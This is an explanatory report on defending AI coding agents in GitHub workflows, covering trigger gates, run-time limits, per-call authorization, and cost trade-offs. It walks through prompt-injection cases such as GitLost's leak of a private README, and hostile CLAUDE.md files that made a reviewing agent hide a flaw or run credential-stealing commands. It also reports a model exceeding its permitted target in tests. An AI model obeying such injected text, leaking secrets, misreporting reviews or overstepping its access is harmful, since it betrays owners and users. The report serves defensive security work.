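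The owner chooses which GitHub tools the agent can call. In an example from GitHub's *Security Architecture*, the agent can read issues, list commits and search code, but it can't delete a repository. Ordinary software enforces the list, so no wording in an issue can add a tool to it. An attacker can still use everything the listed tools do, and owners may underestimate how much that is, as RyotaK showed with the command for viewing an issue.

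The agent runs in a container, a compartment with its own view of the machine's files and network. A second container holds the key for the model and forwards the agent's requests to the model. A third holds the credentials for the GitHub tools. An attacker who steers the agent therefore can't copy a key to use later. They can still make requests that use the key during the run, because the software that holds it doesn't distinguish the agent's requests from those of other code in the agent's container.

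A firewall limits the agent's internet access to listed domains. Coding agents need compilers and many other programs, and installing these inside the container would have meant opening the firewall to more sites. GitHub instead lets the agent use the programs already on the machine, makes most of the machine's files read-only, and hides selected folders. The firewall controls where data can go but not what it contains, so the agent can still leak data by posting it on a permitted site that anyone can read.

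### Staged outputs

The agent can only request changes, as the triage agent did, and GitHub's software holds the requests until the agent finishes. The software then discards requests for any kind of action the owner hasn't allowed and any requests over a set limit, such as three pull requests per run. It also removes credentials and links to unapproved sites. Separate jobs carry out the remaining requests, each with only the permission its action needs.

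Before those jobs start, another AI agent checks the requests and any proposed code for leaked secrets and malicious changes. It can stop the workflow but can't write anything, so an attacker who manipulates it can only get it to approve the requests and code. By default, it uses the same AI engine as the agent it is checking, so wording that fools one may well fool the other. Owners can add conventional security scanners, which don't share that weakness.

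The search for credentials looks only for the exact values of the workflow's secrets, so it would probably miss a secret that the agent had encoded. It also can't detect confidential documents.

Staging also doesn't guarantee human review, so an owner who wants it has to require it. According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow can publish content or even merge a pull request automatically if the owner has configured it to.

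### Why access to a tool isn't permission for every call

An agent's tool list determines whether it can issue refunds, but not whether it should refund a particular amount to a particular account. Mellafe Zuvic calls limiting the available tools capability gating and checking each use of a tool per-call authorization, and examined whether popular software for building agents includes both.

The audit covered the public code of LangChain and its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and Stripe's toolkit for agents that handle payments. All of them let a developer choose the agent's tools, but none by default checks the values in each call against a policy and blocks the call if the check fails. LangChain, for example, finds the tool the model has named, usually checks that the input has the right format, and runs it. That check wouldn't catch an attacker's account number substituted for a merchant's,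 because both have the same format. Stripe's toolkit adds a restricted key and a list of allowed actions, but within those limits it passes on the amount and customer the model supplies. Stripe's own servers may apply further checks, which the audit didn't cover.

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy, ScopeGate, is a piece of ordinary code between the model and its tools. It allows a call only if the call passes these checks:

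1. The tool appears in the operator's policy.
2. Restricted values, such as the destination account, appear on the operator's list.
3. Any amount of money is a real number between zero and a ceiling.
4. An action that needs protection against accidental repetition carries a key that the operator's software, not the model, has supplied.

Anything else fails, including a call that causes an error. The policy must never come from a model's output, because an injection that corrupts the payment request could also corrupt the rules for judging it.

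In the main demonstration, a steered agent called a tool to change a merchant's payout account to the attacker's. LangChain made the change in a mock payment system. With ScopeGate in front of the tool, the same call failed because the attacker's account wasn't on the list of allowed accounts.

All 48 prepared attempts to get around the final version of ScopeGate failed. An earlier prototype had accepted a payment whose amount was "NaN" ("not a number"). Its rule rejected only amounts above the ceiling, and computers treat "NaN is greater than the ceiling" as false. In a later test, the model GLM-5.2 had 40 tries to find a bypass and saw the reason for each refusal. It made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate denied them all.

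ScopeGate's designer wrote the tests that produced these results, and they give more evidence about its security than its convenience. It wrongly refused none of ten legitimate requests made through two models, but with so few trials, the true error rate could be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. A business whose customers often ask for something new would have to keep the lists up to date or have people handle the exceptions.

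ScopeGate also checks only one call at a time. Ten refunds just below the ceiling could each pass, even if their total were far more than the operator would accept. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) favour an authorization decision at each tool call, because an agent's plans may have drifted far from what its user asked for. They name limits on the combined effect of many permitted actions as one of the main remaining gaps.

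### When an approved command does more than it names

Checking a call's arguments works best when the arguments describe what will happen. A payment request names the account and the amount, but a shell command may name only a script. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `npm run build`, a common command for preparing a JavaScript program. A project can attach another script that runs first, and someone can change that script to download something from the internet without changing the command submitted for approval.

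In 111 cases, the researchers compared the approval record with what the approved command did. In 40, the record's explicit fields left out at least one kind of effect, such as writing a file or using the network. Adding general knowledge of what each command does reduced this to 17 cases, and inspecting the project's settings as well reduced it to 13.

They also tried predicting a command's effects before it ran. On 17 workflows, adding the predictions to the record cut undisclosed effects from ten to three. But the resulting policy required another approval in 17 of 18 test cases, and in nine of those the command had only the kinds of effects already on the record. A person who gets that many unnecessary requests may start approving them without reading them. For commands like these, a sandbox is a better safeguard than a check on the wording because it restricts whatever the command starts.

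### How much does the model's own resistance add?

A model may also refuse an injected instruction before any of these limits matter. The probability of refusal depends heavily on how the attacker words the instruction. Mellafe Zuvic reports attacks that presented the same dangerous action either as a blunt request or as a step needed to finish the user's task.

| Model | Attempted the action when asked bluntly | Attempted it when it seemed part of the task |
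|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28% | 100% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0% | 57% |
| Mistral Large | 3% | 46% |

A developer who tested Gemma only with blunt attacks would have concluded that it was safe.

The choice of model matters as much as the wording. Among the flagship models in the 27-model comparison described earlier, Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the forbidden action, and GLM-5.2 attempted it in 9% of trials. Among the cheaper models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite attempted it in 98% of trials, and GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted it every time. An owner who switches to a cheaper model could therefore lose most of this protection without changing any security settings.

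All these scenarios came from one researcher and lasted a single turn, and the strongest current models are newer. Opus 5, for example, resisted nearly all the attacks in the tests described earlier.

Training may not bring the rate of successful attacks to zero, because some attacks contain nothing that marks them as attacks. "Change the payout account" is a legitimate instruction if it comes from the merchant and attempted theft if it comes from anyone else. A model that always refused it would refuse the merchant too. To tell the cases apart, the model needs reliable information about who is asking, which the wording of a request can't provide. Better training makes an attacker's wording less likely to work, but it doesn't let an owner calculate the worst case, as a payment ceiling does.

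### GitLost

In July 2026, the security company Noma published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that got past several of these limits at once. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue and replied with a public comment, and could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

The test issue looked like a note from a sales executive with a list of questions, including one about the contents of a README file in a private repository. The agent fetched the file and posted its contents publicly. MCP.Directory's *GitLost*, which examined the public test files, shows that the agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and that the leaked README held only about one line of test text. The same method could have exposed any file the agent could read.

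SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) calls the attacker "unauthenticated", which is misleading because opening an issue requires a GitHub account. The attacker needed no standing in the organisation but did need someone else to start the run. Levi writes that a GitHub automation assigned the issue, while MCP.Directory reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. Either way, a role check would have applied to whoever assigned the issue, not to the outsider who wrote it. Levi found that the attack also worked with other triggers. An outsider could have started a workflow triggered by opening an issue only if the owner had loosened the default role setting.

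The workflow had most of the protections described above, but each left a gap that the attack exploited.

| Limit | Why the file still came out |
|---|---|
| Read-only access | The agent only had to read the file |
| Credential kept outside the agent's container | The agent could still make requests that used it |
| Firewall | The data left through a GitHub comment, which the workflow allowed |
| One comment per run | One was enough |
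| Content filter | It treats everything in a private repository as trusted |

The model's refusals didn't prevent the leak either. Levi tried several wordings and found that introducing the request with "Additionally" led the model to rework its answer instead of refusing. MCP.Directory takes this to mean that the word got the request past the separate agent that checks outputs. Levi's description better fits a refusal by the main agent, but if the checking agent was running, it must have approved the comment too. Levi doesn't give a success rate for the word, so it may have worked only by chance.

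The content filter failed because it checks whether text is trustworthy, and a private file can be trustworthy and still be secret. GitHub Next acknowledges that the filter can't prevent leaks between repositories. The system behind it labels data from private repositories as secret but doesn't yet act on those labels.

If labels controlled access, the agent would need a private repository's label before it could read anything there, and could then write only to places with the same label. A public comment has no label, so no agent could have both read the README and posted the comment. The rule would also stop an agent with access to private code from giving a stranger a harmless answer in public, so an owner would need separate agents for working with private code and answering publicly.

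A simpler setting would also have stopped the attack. Owners can list the repositories an agent's GitHub tools may read, which amounts to a check on one argument of each call. According to GitHub, if the owner sets a content filter without such a list, the tools can read every repository the credential gives access to.

### Was GitLost GitHub's fault?

Several developers objected that the researchers had caused the leak themselves. The workflow's ordinary permissions covered only its own repository, so the researchers must have supplied a broader credential. GitHub's documentation already advised against that. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* similarly blames excessive permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording.

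The objection is partly right, since Noma didn't break out of the container or steal a key. But the test does show that firewalls, staged outputs and the other limits won't make up for a broad credential, though an owner might assume they would. Levi explains in *GitLost Flaw Lets Attackers Trick GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking Private Repos* that an owner might grant such access so that the agent can use context from several repositories. It isn't publicly known how many organisations have done so on a workflow that reads strangers' issues, so GitLost can't show how common the danger is.

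Noma told GitHub about the attack before publishing it. As of July 2026, GitHub had released no code fix. The Next Web's *'GitLost'* reports that GitHub also hadn't added a warning Noma proposed for its documentation about sharing keys between repositories, or answered questions from The Register. Enforcing the secrecy labels would be a code fix for the leak, and GitHub Next says it plans to do this. The Next Web says the flaw has no code fix, which may be true of the model's tendency to follow instructions in the issue.

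### Mistakes and misuse by permitted users

A trigger gate does not help when a permitted person starts a run for a proper reason and the agent then makes a mistake. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports more than 13,000 internal images that developers at over 300 organisations had published on GitHub through their coding agents. The developers had asked the agents to summarise their work and attach screenshots for review, and the agents put the screenshots where anyone could see them. The images included billing records, according to *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos* (Markovic, 2026).

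No outsider had to steer these agents, and the developers who started them would have passed an identity check every time. A limit on outputs could have helped, for instance by blocking image uploads to a public repository or holding them until the developer confirmed the destination. But the limit would have to cover the route the agent used. Staging comments and pull requests does little if the agent can upload a file some other way.

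Run-time limits can also restrain a permitted user who means harm. Suppose an employee with permission to use a company's payment agent asks it to send money to a friend. A gate would recognise the employee and start the run, but ScopeGate would refuse the payment because the friend's account isn't on the operator's list. It would also refuse if the request came from an injection or a model tampered with during training, because the check doesn't depend on why the agent is attempting the payment.

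The same employee could still misuse whatever the policy permits, for example by sending an unjustified refund to a listed customer. Records help investigate such misuse. GitHub's system logs the agent's network requests, its exchanges with the model and its tool use, so an investigator can reconstruct what the agent did as well as who started it.

Limits restrain permitted users only if those users can't remove them. On GitHub, an agent's limits are set in a workflow file, which people with write access can edit. A project that wants the limits to bind its own members should require a second person to approve any change to that file.

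## Which stops more attacks, a trigger gate or limits on the running agent?

Isbarov and colleagues used the GitInject testing framework to try both kinds of control against the same nine attacks. A gate that refused outsiders stopped all nine, while the best combination of run-time limits stopped seven. But all nine attacks came from outsiders, the people a gate is meant to keep out. Limits do better when hostile text reaches the agent through a trusted person's request, or when the agent itself makes a mistake.

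### Testing on live workflows

For each test, GitInject creates a temporary public repository on GitHub, installs a workflow with an AI agent, submits the attack and checks the result. The researchers used eleven attacks and agents from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline). Not every attack suits every agent, so they tried 23 combinations of attack and workflow, running each five times. The attack worked in 15 of the combinations, and all five runs of each combination gave the same result.

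For attacks that leave a visible trace, such as a credential in a public comment, ordinary software checked whether they had succeeded. Attacks that mislead a review leave no such trace, because they succeed when the review fails to mention a flaw. For these, a model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict.

Isbarov and colleagues ran 69 test cases in three existing simulators, which imitate an agent's tools, and got different results in live tests on GitHub. Fourteen cases worked on GitHub. The simulator AgentDojo predicted four of them, and InjecAgent and ToolEmu predicted none. The simulators lacked files that a real runner contains, so attacks that relied on finding a credential in those files failed. AgentDojo also predicted success in eight cases that failed on GitHub, where the sandbox and network rules can block an attack.

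### The nine attacks

The comparison of defences leaves out the two attacks that arrive through issues, because the defences it covers apply to pull requests. Of the other nine attacks, four steal a credential, four mislead a code review and one runs up the owner's bill.

Six of the nine use configuration-file injection. Before they start work, coding agents look for a file of project instructions (`CLAUDE.md` for Claude, `AGENTS.md` for Codex and `GEMINI.md` for Gemini). Owners use the file to explain things like how to run the tests, and the agent treats its contents as the owner's instructions. But a workflow that reviews a pull request often loads the project with the proposed change applied. If an outsider's change adds or edits the instruction file, the agent follows the outsider's instructions during the review.

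In one of these attacks, the pull request added code to protect a website from forged requests. The code compared secret tokens with an ordinary equality test, which can take slightly longer when more of a guess is right, and that difference can help an attacker work out the token. The pull request also added a `CLAUDE.md` with a statement that a separate security team reviewed such comparisons and an instruction that the reviewer shouldn't flag them. Claude reported the flaw when the file was absent, but wrote that the project handled token comparison appropriately when it was present.

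In the thefts, the injected text told the agent to run a shell command that finds a credential and to include the output in its review. GitHub's standard checkout step, which loads a project's code, leaves the job's GitHub token in a file on the runner, in an encoding that anyone can reverse. Google's software hides the Gemini key from commands the agent runs, but the injected command could read the key from the process that started it. This worked in all five runs when the instruction was in `GEMINI.md`. The same instruction failed every time when it was in the pull request's description, with all three Gemini models tested.

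### What each defence stopped

Isbarov and colleagues also gave the agents five legitimate review tasks, such as spotting a gap in a project's tests, to see how much useful work each defence would prevent. Their author filter is a role gate on the pull request's author, much like the condition Flutter uses.

| Defence | Attacks that still worked (of 9) | Honest tasks completed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
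| None | 9 | 5 |
| Stop the agent from merging changes | 9 | 4 |
| Don't leave the GitHub token on the runner | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files, including the instruction files | 3 | 4 |
| Token, tool and Markdown limits together | 2 | 4 |
| Author filter | 0 | 4 |
| Author filter with all three limits | 0 | 3 |

Each of the four thefts needed a shell command, so restricting tools stopped them all. It didn't stop any of the misled reviews, because an agent can leave something out of a review without using a tool. Preventing the agent from merging changes didn't correct the reviews either, and a maintainer who trusts a misleading review may merge the change by hand.

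Removing Markdown files stopped all six configuration-file attacks, including three of the four attacks that misled a reviewing agent. The fourth attack put its instructions in the pull request's description, disguised as a notice from an internal audit. A reviewing agent normally needs the description to understand the change, so an owner can't simply remove it too.

The running-cost attack also worked despite all three limits, because the owner starts paying as soon as the model reads the text. A description of the maximum length, 65,536 characters, is about 22,100 tokens. Anthropic's action sends the whole conversation to the model again at each step, so the owner pays for the description several times, and even a refusal cost $0.32. A hundred such pull requests would cost between $32 and $111, depending on whether the agent did the requested work, and would use 400 minutes of runner time.

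Those figures are for Claude Opus 4.7, at $5 per million tokens of input and $25 per million of output. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 and $40 for the newer models. If the attack used the same number of tokens, each pull request would cost about $0.51 when the model refused and $1.78 when it complied. An owner could reject very long descriptions before the model starts, but this would also block some legitimate changes.

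Isbarov and colleagues describe another attack on the owner's account. For legal and ethical reasons, they didn't test it. An attacker could fill pull requests with material that breaks the model provider's rules until the provider suspends the owner's key. Limits on the agent's tools wouldn't help, because the provider checks the text before the model responds. A gate would keep the outsider's text from reaching the provider.

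There were too few honest tasks to rank the defences by how much legitimate work they prevent. Restricting tools and removing Markdown each made the agent fail one task, and all three limits together also made it fail only one, so they probably interfered with the same task. The author filter also blocked one. Because that filter refuses every outsider, most of the five tasks must have come from trusted accounts, and it would do worse on a project where outsiders submit most of the changes.

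One of the limits is setting the checkout step not to save the GitHub token. This takes one line and left all five honest tasks working. Isbarov and colleagues recommend it for every repository that uses the step, with or without an agent. It doesn't protect other secrets, such as the Gemini key.

Restricting tools may also protect less than the table suggests, since the researchers tested only thefts that used a shell. Microsoft (2026) found that Anthropic's action could remove secrets from the environment of shell commands but didn't apply the same protection to its file-reading tool. That tool could open a system file containing the workflow's Anthropic key. Anthropic has since blocked access to such files.

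### Why the author filter stopped everything

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because they all came from authors outside the trusted list. Any working author filter would have done the same, and Isbarov and colleagues call the result "a property of the suite rather than of the defense". The result doesn't show how the filter would handle impostors, trusted bots or the other ways past an identity check.

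The filter would also fail if a hostile configuration file were already part of the project. Suppose a maintainer merges an outsider's update to `CLAUDE.md` without noticing a harmful line in it. Whenever a colleague then opens a pull request, the filter correctly lets the run start, and Claude reads the outsider's line as an instruction from the owner. Removing Markdown files before each run would still stop the attack, because Claude would never receive the file.

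An outsider's file can take effect before anyone merges it. Tenable's *Anthropic Claude Code Action Runner Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw involving `.mcp.json`, which lists extra programs Claude can use as tools. Anthropic's action loaded this file from the outsider's branch and enabled every program on the list. If a maintainer asked Claude to look at the pull request, the attacker's code could run on the runner and steal the workflow's secrets. The attacker didn't need to steer the model, and a check on who made the request would have let it through because it came from a maintainer.

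According to OSV's *CVE-2026-47751*, Anthropic fixed this by restoring the project's own copies of `.mcp.json` and the `.claude` folder before Claude starts. An owner could treat `CLAUDE.md` the same way, which would keep the project's instructions and documentation available to the agent. However, the owner would have to add new kinds of file as providers design agents to trust them. During Isbarov and colleagues' study, the kinds of file that agents trust grew from Markdown to include custom commands and tools in other formats.

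It is also unclear how a stranger's pull request would have reached some of these agents. The Claude and Codex reviews used the `pull_request` event, and a run that an outsider starts this way normally doesn't get the model's key. Both actions also check by default that whoever triggered them has write access. Either protection should stop a real stranger, so the test setup must have avoided both, perhaps because the pull requests came from a branch of the test repository. The results are good evidence of what the agents do with a hostile pull request, but weaker evidence that a stranger could get one to them under the default settings.

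For Gemini, the researchers switched to `pull_request_target` so that the workflow would have its secrets. GitHub set December 2 as the date for blocking this event in public repositories unless the owner allows it (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). This block is also a trigger gate, but it checks the type of event rather than who caused it.

In June, GitHub (2026) added a run-time limit for the same event by releasing a version of the checkout step that blocks common ways of loading an outsider's code into these privileged workflows. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* explains how to opt out of both protections and notes that the new checkout step doesn't cover code that a workflow downloads by other means. An owner who wants automatic reviews of outsiders' code may have to turn off at least the first.

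### Human approval before each run

Isbarov and colleagues left maintainer approval out of their table because they were testing fully automatic reviews and consider approval a different service. Requiring approval stops every attack until the maintainer approves the run, but it offers no protection after that.

An approval gate therefore stops only the attacks that the maintainer spots. A hostile `CLAUDE.md` appears in the list of changed files, but it is usually outside the workflow folder, which GitHub tells maintainers to check most carefully. A maintainer who checked only that folder would approve the run.

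Limits reduce the harm from a mistaken approval. Based on the results in the table, such a mistake would leave a project with no limits open to all nine attacks, and a project with the three limits open to two.

The approval setting would not have held back the Gemini workflow, because it doesn't apply to `pull_request_target`. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* reports that GitHub has since added a separate safeguard, which holds runs it considers suspicious until the owner decides.

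### How much depends on the model?

All nine attacks worked without a defence partly because the comparison used models that were vulnerable to them. Isbarov and colleagues tested two configuration-file injection attacks on each of nine models. Both attacks failed against Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 but succeeded against the other seven, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The same models were much better at resisting instructions in the text of a pull request or issue. Leaving aside the running-cost attack, six of the nine resisted everything sent that way. One of the six, Gemini 3.1 Pro, also never attempted the forbidden action in Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of 27 models. But it still followed the attacker's instructions when they were in a file it had been set up to obey.

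Rewording the attacks made no difference for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had another model rephrase two of the attacks ten times each, and every version worked in `CLAUDE.md` and failed in the description. The two attacks also worked through `CLAUDE.md` in all five runs on GitLab and on Hugging Face, two other sites that host code. On Hugging Face, the attempt to steal a token also worked every time through the description, so a model that resists an attack on one platform may not resist it on another.

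Choosing a stronger model can reduce the risk as much as some of the limits do. With the strongest model tested from each provider and no other defence, only three of the nine attacks work: the two that use `GEMINI.md` and the running-cost attack. Removing Markdown files would stop the first two. The author filter's only remaining advantage over limits would then be preventing the running cost, which a model can't do however well it resists injection.

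That calculation relies on very few runs. If an attack fails five times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 43%, at 95% confidence.

The study didn't include the strongest models of late 2026, such as Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. Other tests suggest that recent models resist injection well. On the Gray Swan test, where attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, The Decoder reports 2.6% for Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Fable 5. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives average success rates of 2.9% to 3.8% for attacks hidden in material that GPT-5.6 models read.

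Those rates may not apply to configuration files. A model can learn to ignore instructions in web pages because it isn't supposed to take instructions from them, but a project's instruction file is meant to instruct it. Software that loads the file from the project's own branch avoids the problem, without relying on the model to tell good instructions from bad ones.

### Five threats and two kinds of control

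The nine attacks cover only part of what can go wrong with an agent. The next table compares the two kinds of control across a wider range of threats.

| Threat | Trigger gate | Run-time limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strangers who try to start the agent | Stops them if it identifies them correctly | Reduce what they can steal or change, but may not prevent a misled review |
| Trusted insiders who misuse the agent | Lets them in unless the owner restricts them too | Restrict them as well, if they can't change the limits |
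| Hostile text behind a trusted request | Little effect, unless an approver notices the text | Can hide some of the text and reduce the damage |
| The agent's own errors | No effect once a run starts | Can block some harmful actions |
| Running costs | Prevents the cost of refused requests | Can cap a run's cost, but not prevent it |

A gate based on write access does not stop an insider who has that access. GitHub (2026) now lets an owner allow someone to contribute code without allowing them to start workflows. That would stop a contractor from running the agent, for example, but not a colleague whose job requires running it.

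People with few permissions can also exploit a colleague's request. CodeAnt AI's *How a Triage User Injects Into a Claude Code Action Write Run* describes a flaw open to anyone with GitHub's triage role, which doesn't allow them to change code or start Claude. They could wait for a maintainer to start a run, then move the cutoff meant to exclude anything added afterwards. Claude would then read their text in a run that could edit and commit code. Anthropic rated the flaw as high severity. An owner who trusts everyone with a role in the project equally would overlook this kind of attack.

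Filtering text by author, as GitHub Next recommends for its agents, helps when the hostile text is a stranger's comment that the task doesn't require, but not when the agent has to examine the stranger's text. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* reports that instructions scattered through a software library's source code could make Claude Code and Codex run an attacker's program when a user asked them to check the library for security problems. The user was entitled to request the check, and hiding the library would have made it impossible. A sandbox without credentials would have left the attacker's program much less to steal.

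An agent can exceed its instructions with no attacker involved. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in production, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A trigger gate would have allowed all of these runs. Limits on network access and credentials could have kept many of the actions from having any effect, and would still apply if a later model behaved worse.

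A trigger gate that blocks strangers doesn't prevent overspending when a timer runs the agent too often or a colleague asks it for too much. Preventing that requires a spending cap, which applies no matter who started the run.

Which control stops more attacks depends on how attackers reach the agent. In GitInject, the three limits stopped seven of nine attacks, or 78%. If attacks that arrive through trusted requests resemble those nine, a perfect gate stops more than the limits only when over 78% of all attacks depend on an outsider starting the agent. If that share were 60%, to take a hypothetical figure, a perfect gate alone would let through 40 of every 100 attacks, the limits alone about 22, and the two together about nine.

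## What do closed triggers cost, and how should a trigger policy be chosen?

A trigger policy that blocks all outsiders also blocks those with honest requests. If the agent answers bug reports, the people who file them no longer get a quick reply, and the maintainers have to write replies themselves. These losses are easy to overlook because incident reports don't cover newcomers who give up. An owner can still estimate the losses roughly and compare them with the expected harm from attacks.

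### Who loses when the trigger closes?

On a public repository, a closed trigger mostly affects newcomers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which casual contributors made up 49% of the contributors to popular GitHub projects but made less than 2% of the commits. In the sample for *Does the First Response Matter for Future Contributions?* (2021), about 28% of pull requests were their author's first to that project. Requiring write access can therefore exclude a large share of contributors while affecting little of the code.

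Those people can still open an issue or a pull request, but they have to wait for a person to answer. *IssueLighter* (2026) cites a study of 279 GitHub projects in which developers took an average of five months to close an issue they weren't going to fix. It also cites research on deep-learning compilers, where 42% of reports were false alarms that took about as long to handle as real ones. An agent could take over some of this work. *TianoForge* (2026) reports that a model-based system for sorting bugs in a firmware project was substantially faster than manual sorting. The system also led the researchers to three invalid issues and two pairs of duplicates that nobody had marked.

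The evidence that an open trigger saves maintainers time is stronger than the evidence that it keeps newcomers involved by getting them a quick reply from an agent. Rahman and colleagues cite research showing that contributors sometimes abandon pull requests because nobody responds. *Predicting the First Response Latency of Maintainers and Contributors in Pull Requests* (2023) cites a finding that the delay before the first comment has the most influence on how long a pull request takes. But it notes that the first response often comes from a bot, and a newcomer may not find that as encouraging as a person's reply.

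Some harms of closed triggers would take years to appear. Robles and German (2026), in *Open Source Stewardship Communities*, examine projects whose maintainers use coding agents but restrict code from outsiders. OpenAI's Codex accepts outside code by invitation only, and the web browser Ladybird no longer takes public pull requests. Robles and German worry that such projects will run short of maintainers, because people used to become maintainers by contributing code. Restricting who can start an agent doesn't block that route, but it could slow it if insiders get a review within minutes and outsiders wait weeks.

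Refusing outsiders' code also makes their issues more important. Symfony Language Tools has disabled pull requests, and its maintainers use agents to turn well-understood issues into code. Issues can still carry a stranger's text to a powerful agent, so the project needs a trigger policy for them too.

Many projects have good reasons to restrict outsiders. Afroz, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source*, studied 294 popular repositories and found about 520 more pull requests a week in 2025 than earlier levels predicted. The merge rate for one-time contributors' pull requests was 18% lower than predicted. Afroz and colleagues connect this with a surge in poor AI-generated contributions, although their method can't rule out the effects of other changes that year. They warn of a "rigidity trap", in which a project protects its maintainers' time now by turning away people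 who might have replaced them.

Their survey of 229 open-source practitioners suggests that identity checks are less popular than some other responses. Only 39% said they were likely to require verified identity or an endorsement, compared with 48% for using AI reviewers as a first filter and 73% for stricter automated tests. *You can contribute if you* (2026), a study of projects' AI policies, found that only 8% explicitly treat new and regular contributors differently.

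A business whose support agent accepts only known senders turns away every customer writing for the first time. Some of them have no other convenient way to ask for help, since a person without a GitHub account can't open an issue.

### How carefully do people approve?

An owner can admit strangers by having a person approve each run, but people who approve requests all day tend to stop reading them. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks the user's permission before running many commands. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

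Most of the commands are probably safe, so a high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use the agent on a coding task and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

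These numbers don't apply directly to a maintainer who approves runs. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results to support replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. A maintainer also makes one decision about a whole run, with the stranger's request in front of them, instead of dozens about single commands.

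In that respect, approving a run is more like approving a plan. Claude Code users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of permission prompts. However, many of them probably reject plans because they want the work done differently, not because they've noticed a danger. A hostile issue may also be harder to spot than the command in the experiment, since its author can disguise it or hide part of it.

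The decline over a session probably does carry over to approving runs. A maintainer who approves three runs a week can read each request, but one with 50 waiting will be tempted to approve them without reading. An owner should therefore require approval only for runs that could do serious damage.

People also switch off checks that annoy them, so a check that is too inconvenient may end up protecting nothing. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By default, GitHub requires a person to approve the automated tests on Copilot's pull requests, but administrators can turn this requirement off. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) acknowledges that the requirement slows down feedback.

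### When does an open trigger pay for itself?

Opening a trigger to outsiders is worthwhile if the average request brings in more than it costs:

(1 − m)b − c > m × s × L

Here *m* is the share of requests that are hostile, *b* is the benefit of handling an honest one, and *c* is the cost of a run. On the right, *s* is the chance that a hostile request steers the agent, and *L* is the loss that the run-time limits still allow when it does.

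Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of requests are hostile, each honest request saves $2 of a maintainer's time, each run costs $0.30, and a hostile request steers the agent 5% of the time. Before counting losses from attacks, the average request saves 0.99 × $2 − $0.30 = $1.68. If a steered agent causes a loss of L, the expected loss per request is 0.01 × 0.05 × L, or 0.0005L. Opening the trigger is therefore worthwhile as long as L is below $3,360.

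An agent that can only add labels is well under that limit, but one that could expose the credentials for publishing a popular program, as Cline's did, is almost certainly over it. The owner should also count other people's losses. Cline's users received the altered release, so counting only the company's own losses would have understated the risk of the open trigger.

The result is very sensitive to *s*. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test coding agents against prompt injection in 72 scenarios, each tried ten times. An average of 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, which ran without extra safeguards. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% succeeded when it had full access and 5.8% when its automatic review was on. With the other invented numbers unchanged, the limit on L would be about $187,000 at 0.09% and about $880 at 19%. An owner shouldn't rely on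 the $187,000 figure, because the testers hadn't tailored the attacks to any of these models.

An open trigger can lose money on worthless requests even if no attack ever succeeds. The cURL project ended its bug bounty programme in January 2026, after AI-generated reports had reduced the valid share to about 5%. If only 5% of requests to an agent were worth $2 and the rest nothing, a run that cost $0.30 would lose $0.20 on average. But filtering out a bad report can save a maintainer from reading it, and the agent would break even if that were worth about $0.21 per bad report.

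We can use the same method to work out when a human approver is worth having. Suppose each approval takes a minute of a maintainer's time, worth $1, and the maintainer approves every honest request.

| Share of hostile requests the approver catches | Approval beats an open trigger if L is above | Approval beats a closed trigger if L is below |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about $2,200 | about $13,600 |
| 13.6%, as in Anthropic's experiment | about $14,700 | about $1,600 |

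With a careful approver, an owner can serve strangers with an agent whose trigger would be too risky to leave open. If the approver is as inattentive as Anthropic's testers, approval is never the best choice. The owner does better to leave the trigger open if L is below $3,360 and to close it if L is higher.

### What if the attacker keeps trying?

The break-even formula assumes that the hostile share is fixed, but an attacker can raise it by sending more requests. If each try has a 5% chance of success, 60 independent tries have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

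If those 60 tries were spread among 6,000 requests, the hostile share would still be 1%, and the value of the honest requests would cover a good deal of risk. But suppose the attacker sends all 60 in a week when the agent gets only 100 honest requests. The honest requests bring in $200 and the 160 runs cost $48, leaving $152. If the attacker can cause the loss only once, such as by stealing a key, L now has to be below about $159. A repository with little traffic can therefore tolerate much less risk than the average hostile share suggests, and several quiet months don't show that the trigger is safe.

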